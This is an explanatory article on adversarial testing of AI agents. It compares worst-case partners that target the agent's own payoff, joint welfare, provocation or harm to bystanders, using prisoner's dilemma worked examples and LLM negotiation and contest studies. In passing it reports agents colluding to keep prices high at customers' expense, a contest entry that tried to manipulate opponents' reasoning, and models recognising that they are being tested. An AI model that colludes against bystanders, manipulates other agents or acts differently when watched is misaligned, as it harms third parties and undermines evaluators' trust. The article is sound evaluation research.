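# Worst for whom? Own payoff, joint welfare, conflict and bystander harm as targets in adversarial tests of AI agents

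## Background: testing an agent through the partners it meets

AI agents are systems that act on someone's behalf. They negotiate, make purchases or write software, and they increasingly deal with other AI agents. Adversarial testing puts an agent together with other agents that a tester has chosen to bring out its worst results. Before running such a test, the tester has to decide whose bad outcome counts as the worst.

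A retailer and a manufacturer might each have an AI agent negotiate a supply contract. The two agents agree on a quantity and a payment. The retailer's customers have no say in the deal, but they may face higher prices or empty shelves because of it. To test whether the retailer's agent is safe to use, a tester must choose a negotiator to put opposite it. A greedy negotiator will show how much money the retailer can lose. One that would rather wreck the deal than reach a fair one will show how much of the trade's value can disappear. One that opens with threats tests whether the retailer's agent threatens back. One that proposes that both firms raise prices together tests whether the agent joins a scheme that benefits the firms at the customers' expense. The same agent may do well in one of these tests and badly in another.

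The retailer's agent is the *evaluated agent*, which many papers call the focal agent. The negotiator it faces is its *partner*, meaning any other agent acting in the same interaction, whether friendly or hostile. The customers are *bystanders* because the outcome affects them but they take no action in the interaction.

Firms already delegate bargaining of this kind. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, point to Walmart, which uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. Against other companies' top models, Google's top model took 67% of the gains from trade as a buyer, while Alibaba's kept 27% as a seller.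 Swapping which company's model bought and which sold changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Yet 98.9% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the deals captured 95.4% of the available gains before accounting for losses from delay. A tester who measures only the total gains may therefore miss large differences between partners in how much one firm receives. Both measures cover only the two firms.

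A partner's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its model. In Liang and Xu's data, the degree of patience that the experimenters wrote into the prompts changed the split more than the choice of model did. But in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where employees' agents traded books, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A tester should therefore specify both the partner's model and its instructions.

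### Games, policies and payoffs

In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a rule that assigns each player a number, the *payoff*, based on everyone's actions. A *policy* is a player's complete plan of play. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines it as giving the probability of each action, given everything the player has observed and done so far. In a game with many steps, the quantity of interest is usually the *return*, the expected total of a player's payoffs.

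Once the partners' policies are fixed, they become part of the evaluated agent's environment, because they help determine the results of the agent's actions. Replacing a partner therefore gives the agent a new task, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

In a *zero-sum* game, such as poker between two people, the payoffs always add up to zero. Whatever one player loses the other gains, so a partner that hurts the evaluated agent also benefits itself. Most dealings between firms are *general-sum*, meaning that the total depends on how the players act. A partner can hurt both the agent and itself, or both can gain. A test can therefore measure *joint welfare*, a single score built from the payoffs of all players, by default their sum.

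The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the evaluated agent's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, when each could have had 3. Joint welfare is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect.

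In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The policy *tit-for-tat*, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, and that the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *p*). An agent that always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating earns less than defecting at any value of *p*.

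### Average case and worst case

An average-case test pairs the agent with a range of partners and averages its results. A worst-case test looks for the partner with whom the agent's result is lowest. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines both for a policy π and a set of scenarios, each of which fixes the partners. If U(π, σ) is the expected payoff of π in scenario σ, the average-case score is the mean of U over the set and the worst-case score is the minimum. The paper also defines maximum *regret*, the largest gap in any scenario between the payoff of the best possible policy for that scenario and the payoff of π.

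The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how average payoff, worst-case payoff and regret differ. Suppose the evaluated agent always cooperates, and the set contains two partners, tit-for-tat and one that always defects. Over a long game the agent earns 3 a round with tit-for-tat and 0 with the defector, so its average is 1.5 and its worst case is 0. If nine in ten partners play tit-for-tat, the average rises to 2.7 but the worst case stays at 0. Worst-case testing is therefore appealing when nobody knows whom an agent will meet, because the score does not depend on a guess about how common each kind of partner is. The drawback is that one very harsh partner can determine the whole score, even if no agent could do well against it. Regret accounts for this by comparing the agent's payoff with the best possible payoff against the same partner. Against the constant defector that best payoff is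 1 a round, so the cooperating agent's regret is 1, whereas its shortfall from mutual cooperation would be 3.

The minimum covers only the partners in the set, and a worse one may exist outside it. "Worst" also means only worst for the agent, because Villin and colleagues define U as the mean payoff of the evaluated agent's own copies. The mathematics would work with other measures too, so a tester could replace U with joint welfare, or with the loss to the retailer's customers, and search for the partner that makes that outcome as bad as possible.

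### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A bad result with a chosen partner can occur because the agent lacks a skill, or because it has the skill but is inclined to act badly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a *capability* as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and *propensities* (also called *dispositions*) as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to guide someone in building a bioweapon and still refuse. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), predictions of how well AI systems would perform improved when they took into account propensities as well as capabilities.

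In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest models never did. This pattern suggests that a negotiator that signed away its employer's profit had simply miscalculated, though it might look generous to the other side, and a tester could easily confuse the two.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, has listed 27 properties that it considers relevant to how interactions between agents turn out. The list, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, describes altruism as a readiness to benefit others at a material cost to oneself, and trustworthiness as keeping commitments even when that is costly. Its hostile properties include spite, which it classes under preferences that "directly disvalue others benefiting", and coerciveness, the effective use of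 coercion or threats. It defines coerciveness as an ability, not as a tendency to make threats. The list also includes exploitability, roughly how easily others can take advantage of the agent. It omits vengefulness, but the foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, names vengefulness alongside spite as an example of a disposition worth measuring.

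The foundation avoids sorting these properties into good and bad. A tendency to punish may hold a group together or start a feud. Few firms would deploy an altruistic agent that doesn't protect itself and cooperates with everyone regardless of how they behave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which supplies written test items for 28 propensities, treats cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) as separate traits. An agent can score high on both, as a good player in a team sport would.

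Written test items take few resources and can isolate one trait at a time, but some dispositions appear only with a particular partner. An agent can't act vengefully until somebody wrongs it, and a promise tests trustworthiness only if the agent would gain by breaking it. The foundation warns that an agent may display a property in one group and not in another.

The foundation is nonetheless sceptical of judging agents by simulated dilemmas alone. The prisoner's dilemma appears often in the training data, small changes in wording can alter what a model does, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apparent cooperation may also reflect an agent too inept to pursue its own interest. The foundation would rather measure properties one by one and use simulations to check whether those properties predict what happens in a group. The objection about ineptitude is weaker for the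 strongest negotiators in Liang and Xu's study than for the weakest, but the others apply to capable agents too.

### Whose payoffs the scores count

Melting Pot, a test suite from Google DeepMind, is widely used to test agents through their partners. Each test scenario combines a simulated world with a *background population* of ready-made agents that the evaluated agents have never met. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), has more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. The evaluated agents outnumber the background agents in *resident* mode and are the minority in *visitor* mode. Leibo and colleagues compare the situation to that of a carmaker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic.

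The score is the average return of the *m* players under evaluation. It excludes the returns of the background players.

When an evaluated agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a background player that always cooperates, it scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A defector therefore ranks higher, even though it cuts its partner's payoff from 3 to 0 and joint welfare from 6 to 5. Melting Pot checks for this in its *universalisation* mode, where every player is a copy of the same agent. The agent's average payoff then equals the group's, so a defector earns 1 and a cooperator earns 3.

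The designers left the background players out of the score because total return is always zero in a zero-sum world and so could not serve as a common measure for the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the background players' average return as a secondary measure, since agents might do well while harming everyone around them. This would capture harm to partners but not to bystanders, who have no returns because they are not players.

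A contest built on Melting Pot, with 23 teams and 51 unseen scenarios, gives some idea of what the main score rewards. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each entry was to have each of seven cooperative abilities, such as reciprocity and following conventions, and how well it did in scenarios that required none of them. The top entries stood out in the scenarios that required none. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following, and the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular worlds. This evidence is only suggestive, because some abilities mattered in few scenarios. The researchers also inferred the abilities from the evaluated agents' own returns, so a high estimate means that an entry earned well where cooperation was necessary, and does not directly measure any benefit to partners.

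Concordia applies the same design to language: LLM agents talk to one another, and another model, the game master, determines the results of their actions. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Their general protocol scores an agent by the share of all agents present, including its partners, that play jointly cooperative strategies, but the contest used individual returns. The organisers rescaled each return between the lowest and highest values possible in its scenario and ranked the agents with Elo, the chess rating system.

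Smith and colleagues defend the substitution by saying they built the scenarios so that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. Where that holds, a high return is decent evidence of cooperation. But they say only that defection "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own result, and at least one team saw another way to get a high score. Its entry, peace_agent, tried to manipulate opponents' reasoning in what the team called a zero-sum environment.

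The choice of partners mattered in this contest too. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last by Elo when the six finalists played one another, and fourth by other ranking methods. In one of the contest's scenarios, merchants haggle over fruit they hope to resell at home. Each merchant's return depends on the price they agree on, but the contest doesn't score what their customers will pay.

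## Four kinds of worst partner in one repeated game

Melting Pot and the Concordia contest score agents by their own returns, which leaves out the agents' effects on other people. A game small enough to solve by hand can show how much the choice of score matters. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a tester can work out exactly which partner is worst for each target and compare how five simple agents rank.

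### Definitions

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) ran language models against 240 policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To define the worst partner for any such policy, let *a* be the evaluated agent's policy and *s* the partner's. Over a match, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the agent's total payoff, *v*(*a*, *s*) is the partner's, *b*(*a*, *s*) is a bystander's, and *h*(*a*, *s*) is the amount of hostility the agent starts or prolongs. The tester holds *a* fixed and searches over *s*.

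| Partner | The tester looks for the *s* that |
|---|---|
| Payoff minimiser | minimises *u*(a, s) |
| Welfare minimiser | minimises *u*(a, s) + *v*(a, s) |
| Provoking partner | maximises *h*(a, s) |
| Bystander-harming partner | minimises *b*(a, s) |
| Exploiter | maximises *v*(a, s) |

The exploiter is on the list because testers can easily confuse it with the payoff minimiser. A payoff minimiser accepts any loss to itself to hurt the agent, while an exploiter hurts the agent only when doing so raises its own payoff. They are the same partner in a two-player zero-sum game but can behave very differently in a general-sum one.

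The rules of the game fix the players' payoffs, but hostility needs a definition. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) studied how three early language models played the dilemma and counted two kinds of event that are useful here. An "uncalled" defection either opens the match or follows a cooperative move by the partner. A "penalty" occurs when the partner defects and then returns to cooperating, but the agent keeps defecting. In both cases the agent defects although its partner did not defect in the previous round, so *h* can be the number of such defections. This count excludes direct retaliation, where the agent defects in the round after its partner does.

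### Ten rounds and five agents

The payoffs in each round are the same as before: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his tournaments between computer programs around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the second tournament from the surviving code.

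The five agents are:

- **Always defect (AD)**, which defects in every round.
- **Tit for tat (TFT)**, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner.
- **Grim trigger (GT)**, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the match.
- **Tit for two tats (TF2T)**, which cooperates unless its partner defected in both of the previous two rounds.
- **Always cooperate (AC)**, which cooperates in every round.

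The table gives the results when the partner knows the agent's policy and that the match lasts ten rounds. The provocation column uses one fixed partner for all five agents, and the last column concerns a customer affected by both players' moves.

| Agent | Lowest own payoff | Lowest joint payoff | Own payoff against an exploiter | Joint payoff against an exploiter | Joint payoff after a provocation | Customer's largest loss |
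|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| TFT | 9 | 23 | 27 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| GT | 9 | 23 | 27 | 59 | 26 | 40 |
| TF2T | 8 | 26 | 12 | 54 | 59 | 40 |
| AC | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 59 | 40 |

### Lowest own payoff and lowest joint payoff

The payoff minimiser defects in every round against all five agents. AD then gets 1 a round, for a total of 10. TFT and GT cooperate in round 1 and get 0, then defect in the other nine rounds, for a total of 9. TF2T responds only after two defections, so it gets 0 in each of the first two rounds and 1 in each of the other eight, for a total of 8. AC gets 0 in every round, for a total of 0.

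The partner can't lower these totals by sometimes cooperating. If it cooperates while TFT is retaliating, TFT gets 5 in that round, and the partner can at best hold it to 0 in the next. TFT therefore gets at least 5 points over the two rounds, compared with 2 under constant defection. TF2T also gets 5 if the partner cooperates while it is retaliating, and then gets 0 in at most the next two rounds. That gives it at least 5 points over three rounds, compared with 3 under constant defection. GT never returns to cooperation, so the partner gains nothing by appeasing it.

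No policy can guarantee itself more than 10 in this game, because a partner that always defects holds any agent to at most 1 a round. The highest payoff a player can guarantee itself is called its *security level*. AD reaches this level, TFT and GT guarantee 9, and AC guarantees 0.

The welfare minimiser also defects in every round. Against AD, both players defect in all ten rounds, for a total joint payoff of 20. TFT and GT each cooperate only in round 1, so the joint payoff is 5 in that round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 23. TF2T cooperates in two rounds, which raises the total to 26. AC always cooperates, so the joint payoff is 5 in every round and the total is 50.

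The two rankings are exact opposites, even though they come from the same matches against the same partner. If an agent cooperates in *n* of the ten rounds against a constant defector, it earns 10 − *n*, and the joint payoff is 20 + 3*n*. Each cooperative move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 4. The five agents have *n* equal to 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10. A change that makes one of them safer for its owner against this partner therefore lowers the joint payoff by three times the agent's gain.

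*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. TFT, GT and TF2T all do this, which protects their own payoffs but also makes their lowest joint payoffs far lower than AC's.

AC's 50 is still an odd success, because all 50 points go to the partner that attacked it. If the partner is a fraudster, few people would want an agent that maximises the fraudster's takings. If the partner is a faulty agent belonging to another customer of the same firm, the firm might care about the partner's losses. The sum counts the partner's points equally in both cases. It also doesn't adjust for how difficult the partner was. Welfare regret does, because it is the gap between the joint payoff and the best joint payoff that any agent could have reached with that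 partner.

### The exploiter

Against AD, an exploiter's best strategy is to defect every time, and both players end with 10. Against AC it also defects every time, but it earns 50 and AC earns 0. Against these two agents, the exploiter and the payoff minimiser play identically.

TFT is different because it answers each defection one round later. An exploiter that defects mid-match gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but then has to accept a 0 to restore cooperation or settle for 1 a round while both sides defect. Only a defection in round 10 goes unanswered. The exploiter's best plan is therefore to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which gives it 32 and TFT 27. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the same best reply to TFT in a match of known length. The same plan is best against GT, which also gets 27.

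TF2T ignores single defections. The exploiter therefore cooperates in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 and defects in all the others, including round 10, when it is too late for TF2T to respond. TF2T cooperates throughout. The exploiter gets 5 six times and 3 four times, for a total of 42, and TF2T gets 3 four times, for a total of 12. Axelrod calculated that TF2T would have won his first tournament, but programs that exploited its tolerance hurt it in the second.

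The payoff minimiser is therefore a misleading guide to how a self-interested partner would treat TFT. To push TFT from 27 down to 9, the partner has to cut its own payoff from 32 to 14. A rival firm that wants profit would not do this, but a saboteur might. The agents also rank differently against a minimiser and an exploiter. AD has the highest guaranteed payoff of the five, yet it earns less against an exploiter than every agent except AC. An exploiter has no reason to cooperate with AD, but it gains by cooperating with TFT until the end.

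*Exploitability* can refer to several measurements. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses it for the most any one player could gain by deviating alone from a given joint strategy. When two copies of the same agent meet, that figure is 0 for AD, 2 for TFT and GT, 12 for TF2T and 20 for AC. Yet two copies of AD earn only 20 between them, while two copies of any other agent earn 60. In a one-round dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues found that joint welfare could rise from 0.4 to 1.0 if the players tolerated an exploitability of 0.1.

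*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) estimates exploitability as the average amount by which adversarial partners' payoffs exceed a benchmark, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff from mutual cooperation. With the exploiter as the only adversary, TFT would again score 2, but AD would score −20, because the exploiter earns much less against AD than it would from mutual cooperation. If exploitability instead meant the agent's own shortfall from mutual cooperation, AD would score 20 and TFT would score 3. AD is the least exploitable agent by the first two measures, but by the third it is more exploitable than any agent except AC.

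The exploiter's results also depend on whether it knows when the match will end. Axelrod hid the length of each match in his second tournament so that no program could save a defection for the final round. If both sides treat another round as likely enough, the exploiter does best to cooperate with TFT and GT throughout, and TFT and GT each earn 3 a round. TF2T would still earn less, because the exploiter can profit from alternating defection and cooperation against it without knowing when the match ends.

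A real partner may also not know which policy it faces. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds each against five fixed policies, including AD, TFT and GT. The model saw only the ten most recent rounds, and different policies can produce the same ten rounds. As mutual defections accumulated in games with TFT, the model increasingly mistook TFT for AD and kept defecting, although TFT would have cooperated again if the model had. A partner that makes this mistake can leave both players with a low payoff even though it is aiming for a high one. The exploiter in the table is therefore an upper limit on what a self-interested partner could take, and a particular partner may take less.

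### A provocation

TFT and GT make identical moves against a constant defector, the exploiter, and a partner that always cooperates. To tell them apart, the tester needs a partner that defects and then cooperates again.

One such partner defects in round 1 and afterwards copies the agent's previous move. Fontana and colleagues call this policy suspicious tit for tat. Every agent faces the same opening defection, and the rest of the game depends on how the agent responds.

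AC and TF2T ignore the opening defection, so the joint payoff is 5 in round 1 and 6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 59. TFT retaliates in round 2, while its partner copies TFT's first move and cooperates. They keep taking turns to defect until the match ends, so each round yields 5, for a total of 50. GT also retaliates in round 2 but then never stops, so both players defect from round 3 on. The joint payoff is 5 in each of the first two rounds and 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 26. AD and its partner defect in all ten rounds, for a total of 20.

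AD finishes last, but the provocation explains little of its result. The tester can check this by using TFT as a control, since it cooperates in round 1 and is otherwise the same as the original partner. With this control, the joint payoff is 60 for AC, TF2T, TFT and GT, and 23 for AD. The opening defection therefore lowers the joint payoff by 1 point with AC or TF2T, 3 with AD, 10 with TFT and 34 with GT. AD is the most hostile agent and GT the most easily provoked. To measure vengefulness, a tester needs the difference in joint payoff between the two matches, not just the joint payoff in one.

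Choosing the partner that maximises *h* leads to a similar conclusion. For AD, the worst partner always cooperates, so all ten of AD's defections count as hostile. For GT, the worst partner defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on, so GT defects eight times after a cooperative move. TFT, TF2T and AC never defect after a cooperative move, so they score 0 with every partner.

By this measure TFT is faultless, although it defects in half the rounds of the provocation match. Each of its defections answers one by its partner, and each of its partner's later defections answers one by TFT. Counting every defection would expose this cycle, but it would also penalise self-defence. The constant defector would then draw out the most defections, with 10 from AD, 9 from TFT and GT, 8 from TF2T and 0 from AC. The table's first column has the same numbers, but there a high number counted in the agent's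 favour. No count of defections alone can separate reasonable retaliation from a feud, so the joint payoff is useful as well.

Two TFT players who occasionally make the wrong move by accident fall into the same alternating defections that a deliberate provocation causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, their average payoff in a long match approaches that of two players who choose at random. With these payoffs, that is 2.25 a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament and flipped 1% of all moves, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%.

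A real partner that provokes an unknown agent risks ending cooperation for good, because the agent may be GT. A tester can start a new match, and so can try provocations that a sensible partner would avoid.

### A customer outside the game

So far, cooperation has only helped the players. Now suppose they are two sellers of the same product. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. In each round a bystander, the customer, loses 4 if both sellers keep their prices high, 2 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

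The worst partner for the customer always cooperates. Each cooperative move directly takes 2 from the customer and doesn't make any of the five agents less cooperative later. TFT, GT, TF2T and AC cooperate with it in every round, so the customer loses 4 in each of the ten rounds, or 40 in total. AD undercuts it in every round, and the customer loses 20 in total.

A partner that looks entirely friendly in a test of joint welfare is thus the most harmful one here. A tester who tried only hostile partners would miss this harm, because hostile partners keep prices low. The four agents that tie at 40 include both the easiest to exploit, AC, and two of the hardest, TFT and GT.

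Published measures of cooperation are sometimes ambiguous in this way. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scores models in a game between two producers who each decide how much to sell. Its "cooperativeness" score is an index of collusion, which equals 1 when the producers choose the quantity that maximises their combined profit and 0 when they sell at least as much as they would in ordinary competition. Buyers of the goods would prefer models with low scores.

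Arumugam and colleagues begin with a similar worry. In their example, two purchasing agents settle into a pricing pattern that suits both employers but raises costs for consumers. Their training method has separate penalties for exploitability, collusion and external harm, and uses different partners to estimate exploitability and collusion. This separation fits the worked example, in which the partner that exposes AC's weakness reveals nothing about high prices. In social dilemmas, however, they measure external harm as the players' shortfall from the best joint payoff. Two sellers who kept prices high in every round would have no shortfall, even though the customer would lose the maximum. Only the collusion penalty could catch this case, and the designer would first have to classify high prices as harmful coordination.

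Das and Dube describe a game in which their model met a partner that always cooperated. The model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every remaining round. An agent that did the same in the ten-round game would earn 36 instead of the 30 it would get by cooperating throughout. Its defection would lower the sellers' joint payoff from 60 to 57, but would also reduce the customer's loss from 40 to 34.

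A total that also counts the customer's payoff doesn't distinguish between the five agents, even though they fail in opposite ways. One round is then worth 2 if both sellers cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The lowest possible total is 20 for every agent. AD reaches it with a partner that always defects, and the other four reach it with a partner that always cooperates.

The customer's column depends on what the moves stand for. If cooperation meant sharing information about dangerous defects in the product, customers would benefit. The worst partner for them would then be one that never shares, and AC would be the safest of the five agents.

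### How far the rankings depend on the payoffs

Halpern describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the exploited player gets −5 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. When only one player defects, the joint payoff is 0, less than the 2 from mutual defection. The welfare minimiser's best plan is now to do the opposite of whatever the agent is about to do, so that exactly one of them defects in every round.

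It can do this against all five agents. It cooperates every time with AD and defects every time with AC. With TFT it alternates, starting with a defection. With GT it defects once and then always cooperates. With TF2T it repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once. The joint payoff is 0 in every round, so the five agents tie.

| Agent | Lowest own payoff with −5 | Lowest joint payoff with −5 |
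|---|---|---|
| AD | 10 | 0 |
| TFT | −4 | 0 |
| GT | 4 | 0 |
| TF2T | −22 | 0 |
| AC | −50 | 0 |

The reversal between own payoff and joint payoff no longer occurs, and no single partner is now the worst by both measures. The welfare minimiser now gives AD 50 points and loses 50 itself, while the payoff minimiser still defects against AD and limits AD to 10.

The lowest own payoffs of TFT and GT also differ now. A partner can defect, cooperate while TFT retaliates, and defect again as soon as TFT returns to cooperation. TFT loses 5 and then gains 5 in each cycle, so it averages 0 a round, compared with 1 under steady mutual defection. If the partner also defects in round 10, TFT's total is −4. GT never returns to cooperation, so a partner can exploit it only once, and its total is 4. This is an advantage here, although it did a lot of damage after a provocation.

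The tie appears whenever the exploited player's payoff is −3 or lower, not only at −5. When one player defects, the joint payoff is 5 plus the exploited player's payoff, and mutual defection yields 2, so the reversal holds only if the exploited player gets more than −3. Otherwise, a partner that can predict the agent's moves brings every agent down to the same joint total. The usual definition of the dilemma doesn't settle which case applies, because it doesn't compare the joint payoffs of one-sided and mutual defection. It ranks the four individual payoffs, and writers often add, as Knight and colleagues do, that mutual cooperation must have a higher total than one-sided defection. Halpern's payoff table, unlike his text, lists −3 for each player when both defect. With that number, mutual defection is again the worst joint outcome, and the reversal returns.

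The worst partner can also depend on how a tester combines the two payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-like safety scenarios, compares three measures of welfare: the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worse-off player, and a product that rewards both size and equality. The same outcome is best under all three in 90% of its scenarios, so the benchmark reports results mainly for the sum. That agreement does not guarantee that the same partner is worst under all three.

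The partner can also minimise the payoff of whichever player ends up worse off. Under the original payoffs, with 0 for the exploited player, TFT then ranks first with 9, followed by TF2T with 8 and GT with 5, while AD and AC tie for last with 0. AC scores 0 because it gets nothing against a partner that always defects, and AD scores 0 because a partner that always cooperates gets nothing against it. GT falls behind TFT because a partner that defects once against GT and then cooperates for nine rounds ends with 5 points. When the partner minimised the sum of the two payoffs, AC ranked far ahead of the other four agents, and TFT and GT scored the same.

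## Partners that lower the evaluated agent's own payoff

Most published attacks on game-playing agents try to lower the evaluated agent's own payoff. In two-player poker or Go, it makes no difference whether the attacker minimises the agent's payoff or maximises its own, because these games are zero-sum. In a negotiation, the choice between these attackers can determine whether the agent looks safe or helpless.

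### Two meanings of exploitability

For a fixed policy *a*, the lowest payoff that any partner can inflict is the policy's guarantee:

*g*(*a*) = min *u*(*a*, *s*), taken over all partners *s*.

The security level is the best guarantee that any policy achieves:

*V* = max *g*(*a*), taken over all policies *a*.

Exploitability can mean the evaluated agent's loss, *V* − *g*(*a*). In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this loss is 10 for an agent that always cooperates and 1 for tit for tat.

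The other meaning is the deviator's gain, the amount one player could add to its own payoff by departing from a reference way of playing. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, average this gain over all *N* players:

*e* = (1/*N*) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff when everybody follows the reference policies, and *d*ᵢ is the highest payoff player *i* can get by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. When *e* is zero, no player can gain by changing only its own policy, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

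Papers often describe a measure of the evaluated agent's payoff but compute one of the deviator's. Gray and colleagues call their formula a measure of worst-case performance, although it contains only the deviator's payoffs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and describes it as a policy's "expected payoff deficit" against an optimal adversary.

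This does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where *v*(*a*, *s*) = −*u*(*a*, *s*) for every partner *s*. The partner that maximises *v* also minimises *u*, so the exploiter and the payoff minimiser are the same. The two meanings of exploitability also agree. If both sides play optimally and may randomise, the agent gets *V* and its partner gets −*V*. Against policy *a*, the exploiter gets −*g*(*a*), which is *V* − *g*(*a*) more than −*V*, and the agent loses the same amount. Li and colleagues' description therefore fits their formula in two-player poker, one of the games on which they tested their programs.

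The proof depends on the payoffs having a fixed sum. If *w* is the joint payoff, the exploiter maximises *v* = *w* − *u*, while the minimiser maximises −*u*. When the partner's choice can change *w*, the exploiter has a reason to keep *w* high that the minimiser lacks.

### A bargain that one player can ruin

Halpern gives an example in which the two partners behave in opposite ways. A group of agents is bargaining. If all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. The two-player payoffs are as follows, with the evaluated agent's first.

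| | Partner stays | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent leaves** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the evaluated agent stays. An exploiter also stays, because it gets 2 by staying and 1 by leaving, and the agent gets 2. A payoff minimiser leaves, giving up 1 point to reduce the agent's payoff by 2. The agent's guarantee is therefore 0, below the security level of 1 that it could have reached by leaving. Measuring only the deviator's gain would miss this risk, because that gain is also 0 when staying is the reference policy for both.

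Halpern explains the difference with two terms from his work with Abraham and others. A set of policies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating. It is *t-immune* if no player who follows their policy is worse off when up to *t* others deviate. The bargain is resilient against coalitions of any size, since no payoff in the game exceeds 2, but it isn't even 1-immune. With a hundred players, one who leaves gives up 1 point and makes the other 99 lose a total of 198.

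An exploiter tests resilience, which means that a partner cannot gain, while a payoff minimiser tests immunity, which means that a partner cannot hurt the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, any partner that hurts the agent also gains, so resilience implies immunity. In other games, a tester needs to check each separately.

The size of the coalition also matters. In another of Halpern's examples, every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and everyone else gets 0. Any other combination gives everyone 0. When the others all choose 0, a lone exploiter gains nothing by choosing 1, but two exploiters who both choose 1 double their payoffs and leave everyone else with 0.

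Halpern argues for checking immunity even if real partners are thought to be self-interested, because players also deviate when their computers are faulty, when they misunderstand the game, or when they want something the designer didn't foresee. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, users gained nothing by sharing files and risked a lawsuit. Almost 70% of users shared none, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. An exploiter built on the wrong payoffs would not behave like the partners an agent meets in practice.

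Some games have no policies that are both resilient and immune. A trusted mediator, who collects the players' private information and tells each of them what to do, sometimes makes such policies possible. If there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* players, they can replace the mediator by exchanging messages, without knowing one another's payoffs. This requires at least seven players even when *k* = *t* = 1, so the result does not apply to two agents negotiating a contract.

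### Attacks on robots and Go programs

The best-known experiments use only two-player zero-sum games, which avoids the choice between the two partners. In these experiments, the evaluated agent is called the victim and its partner the adversary.

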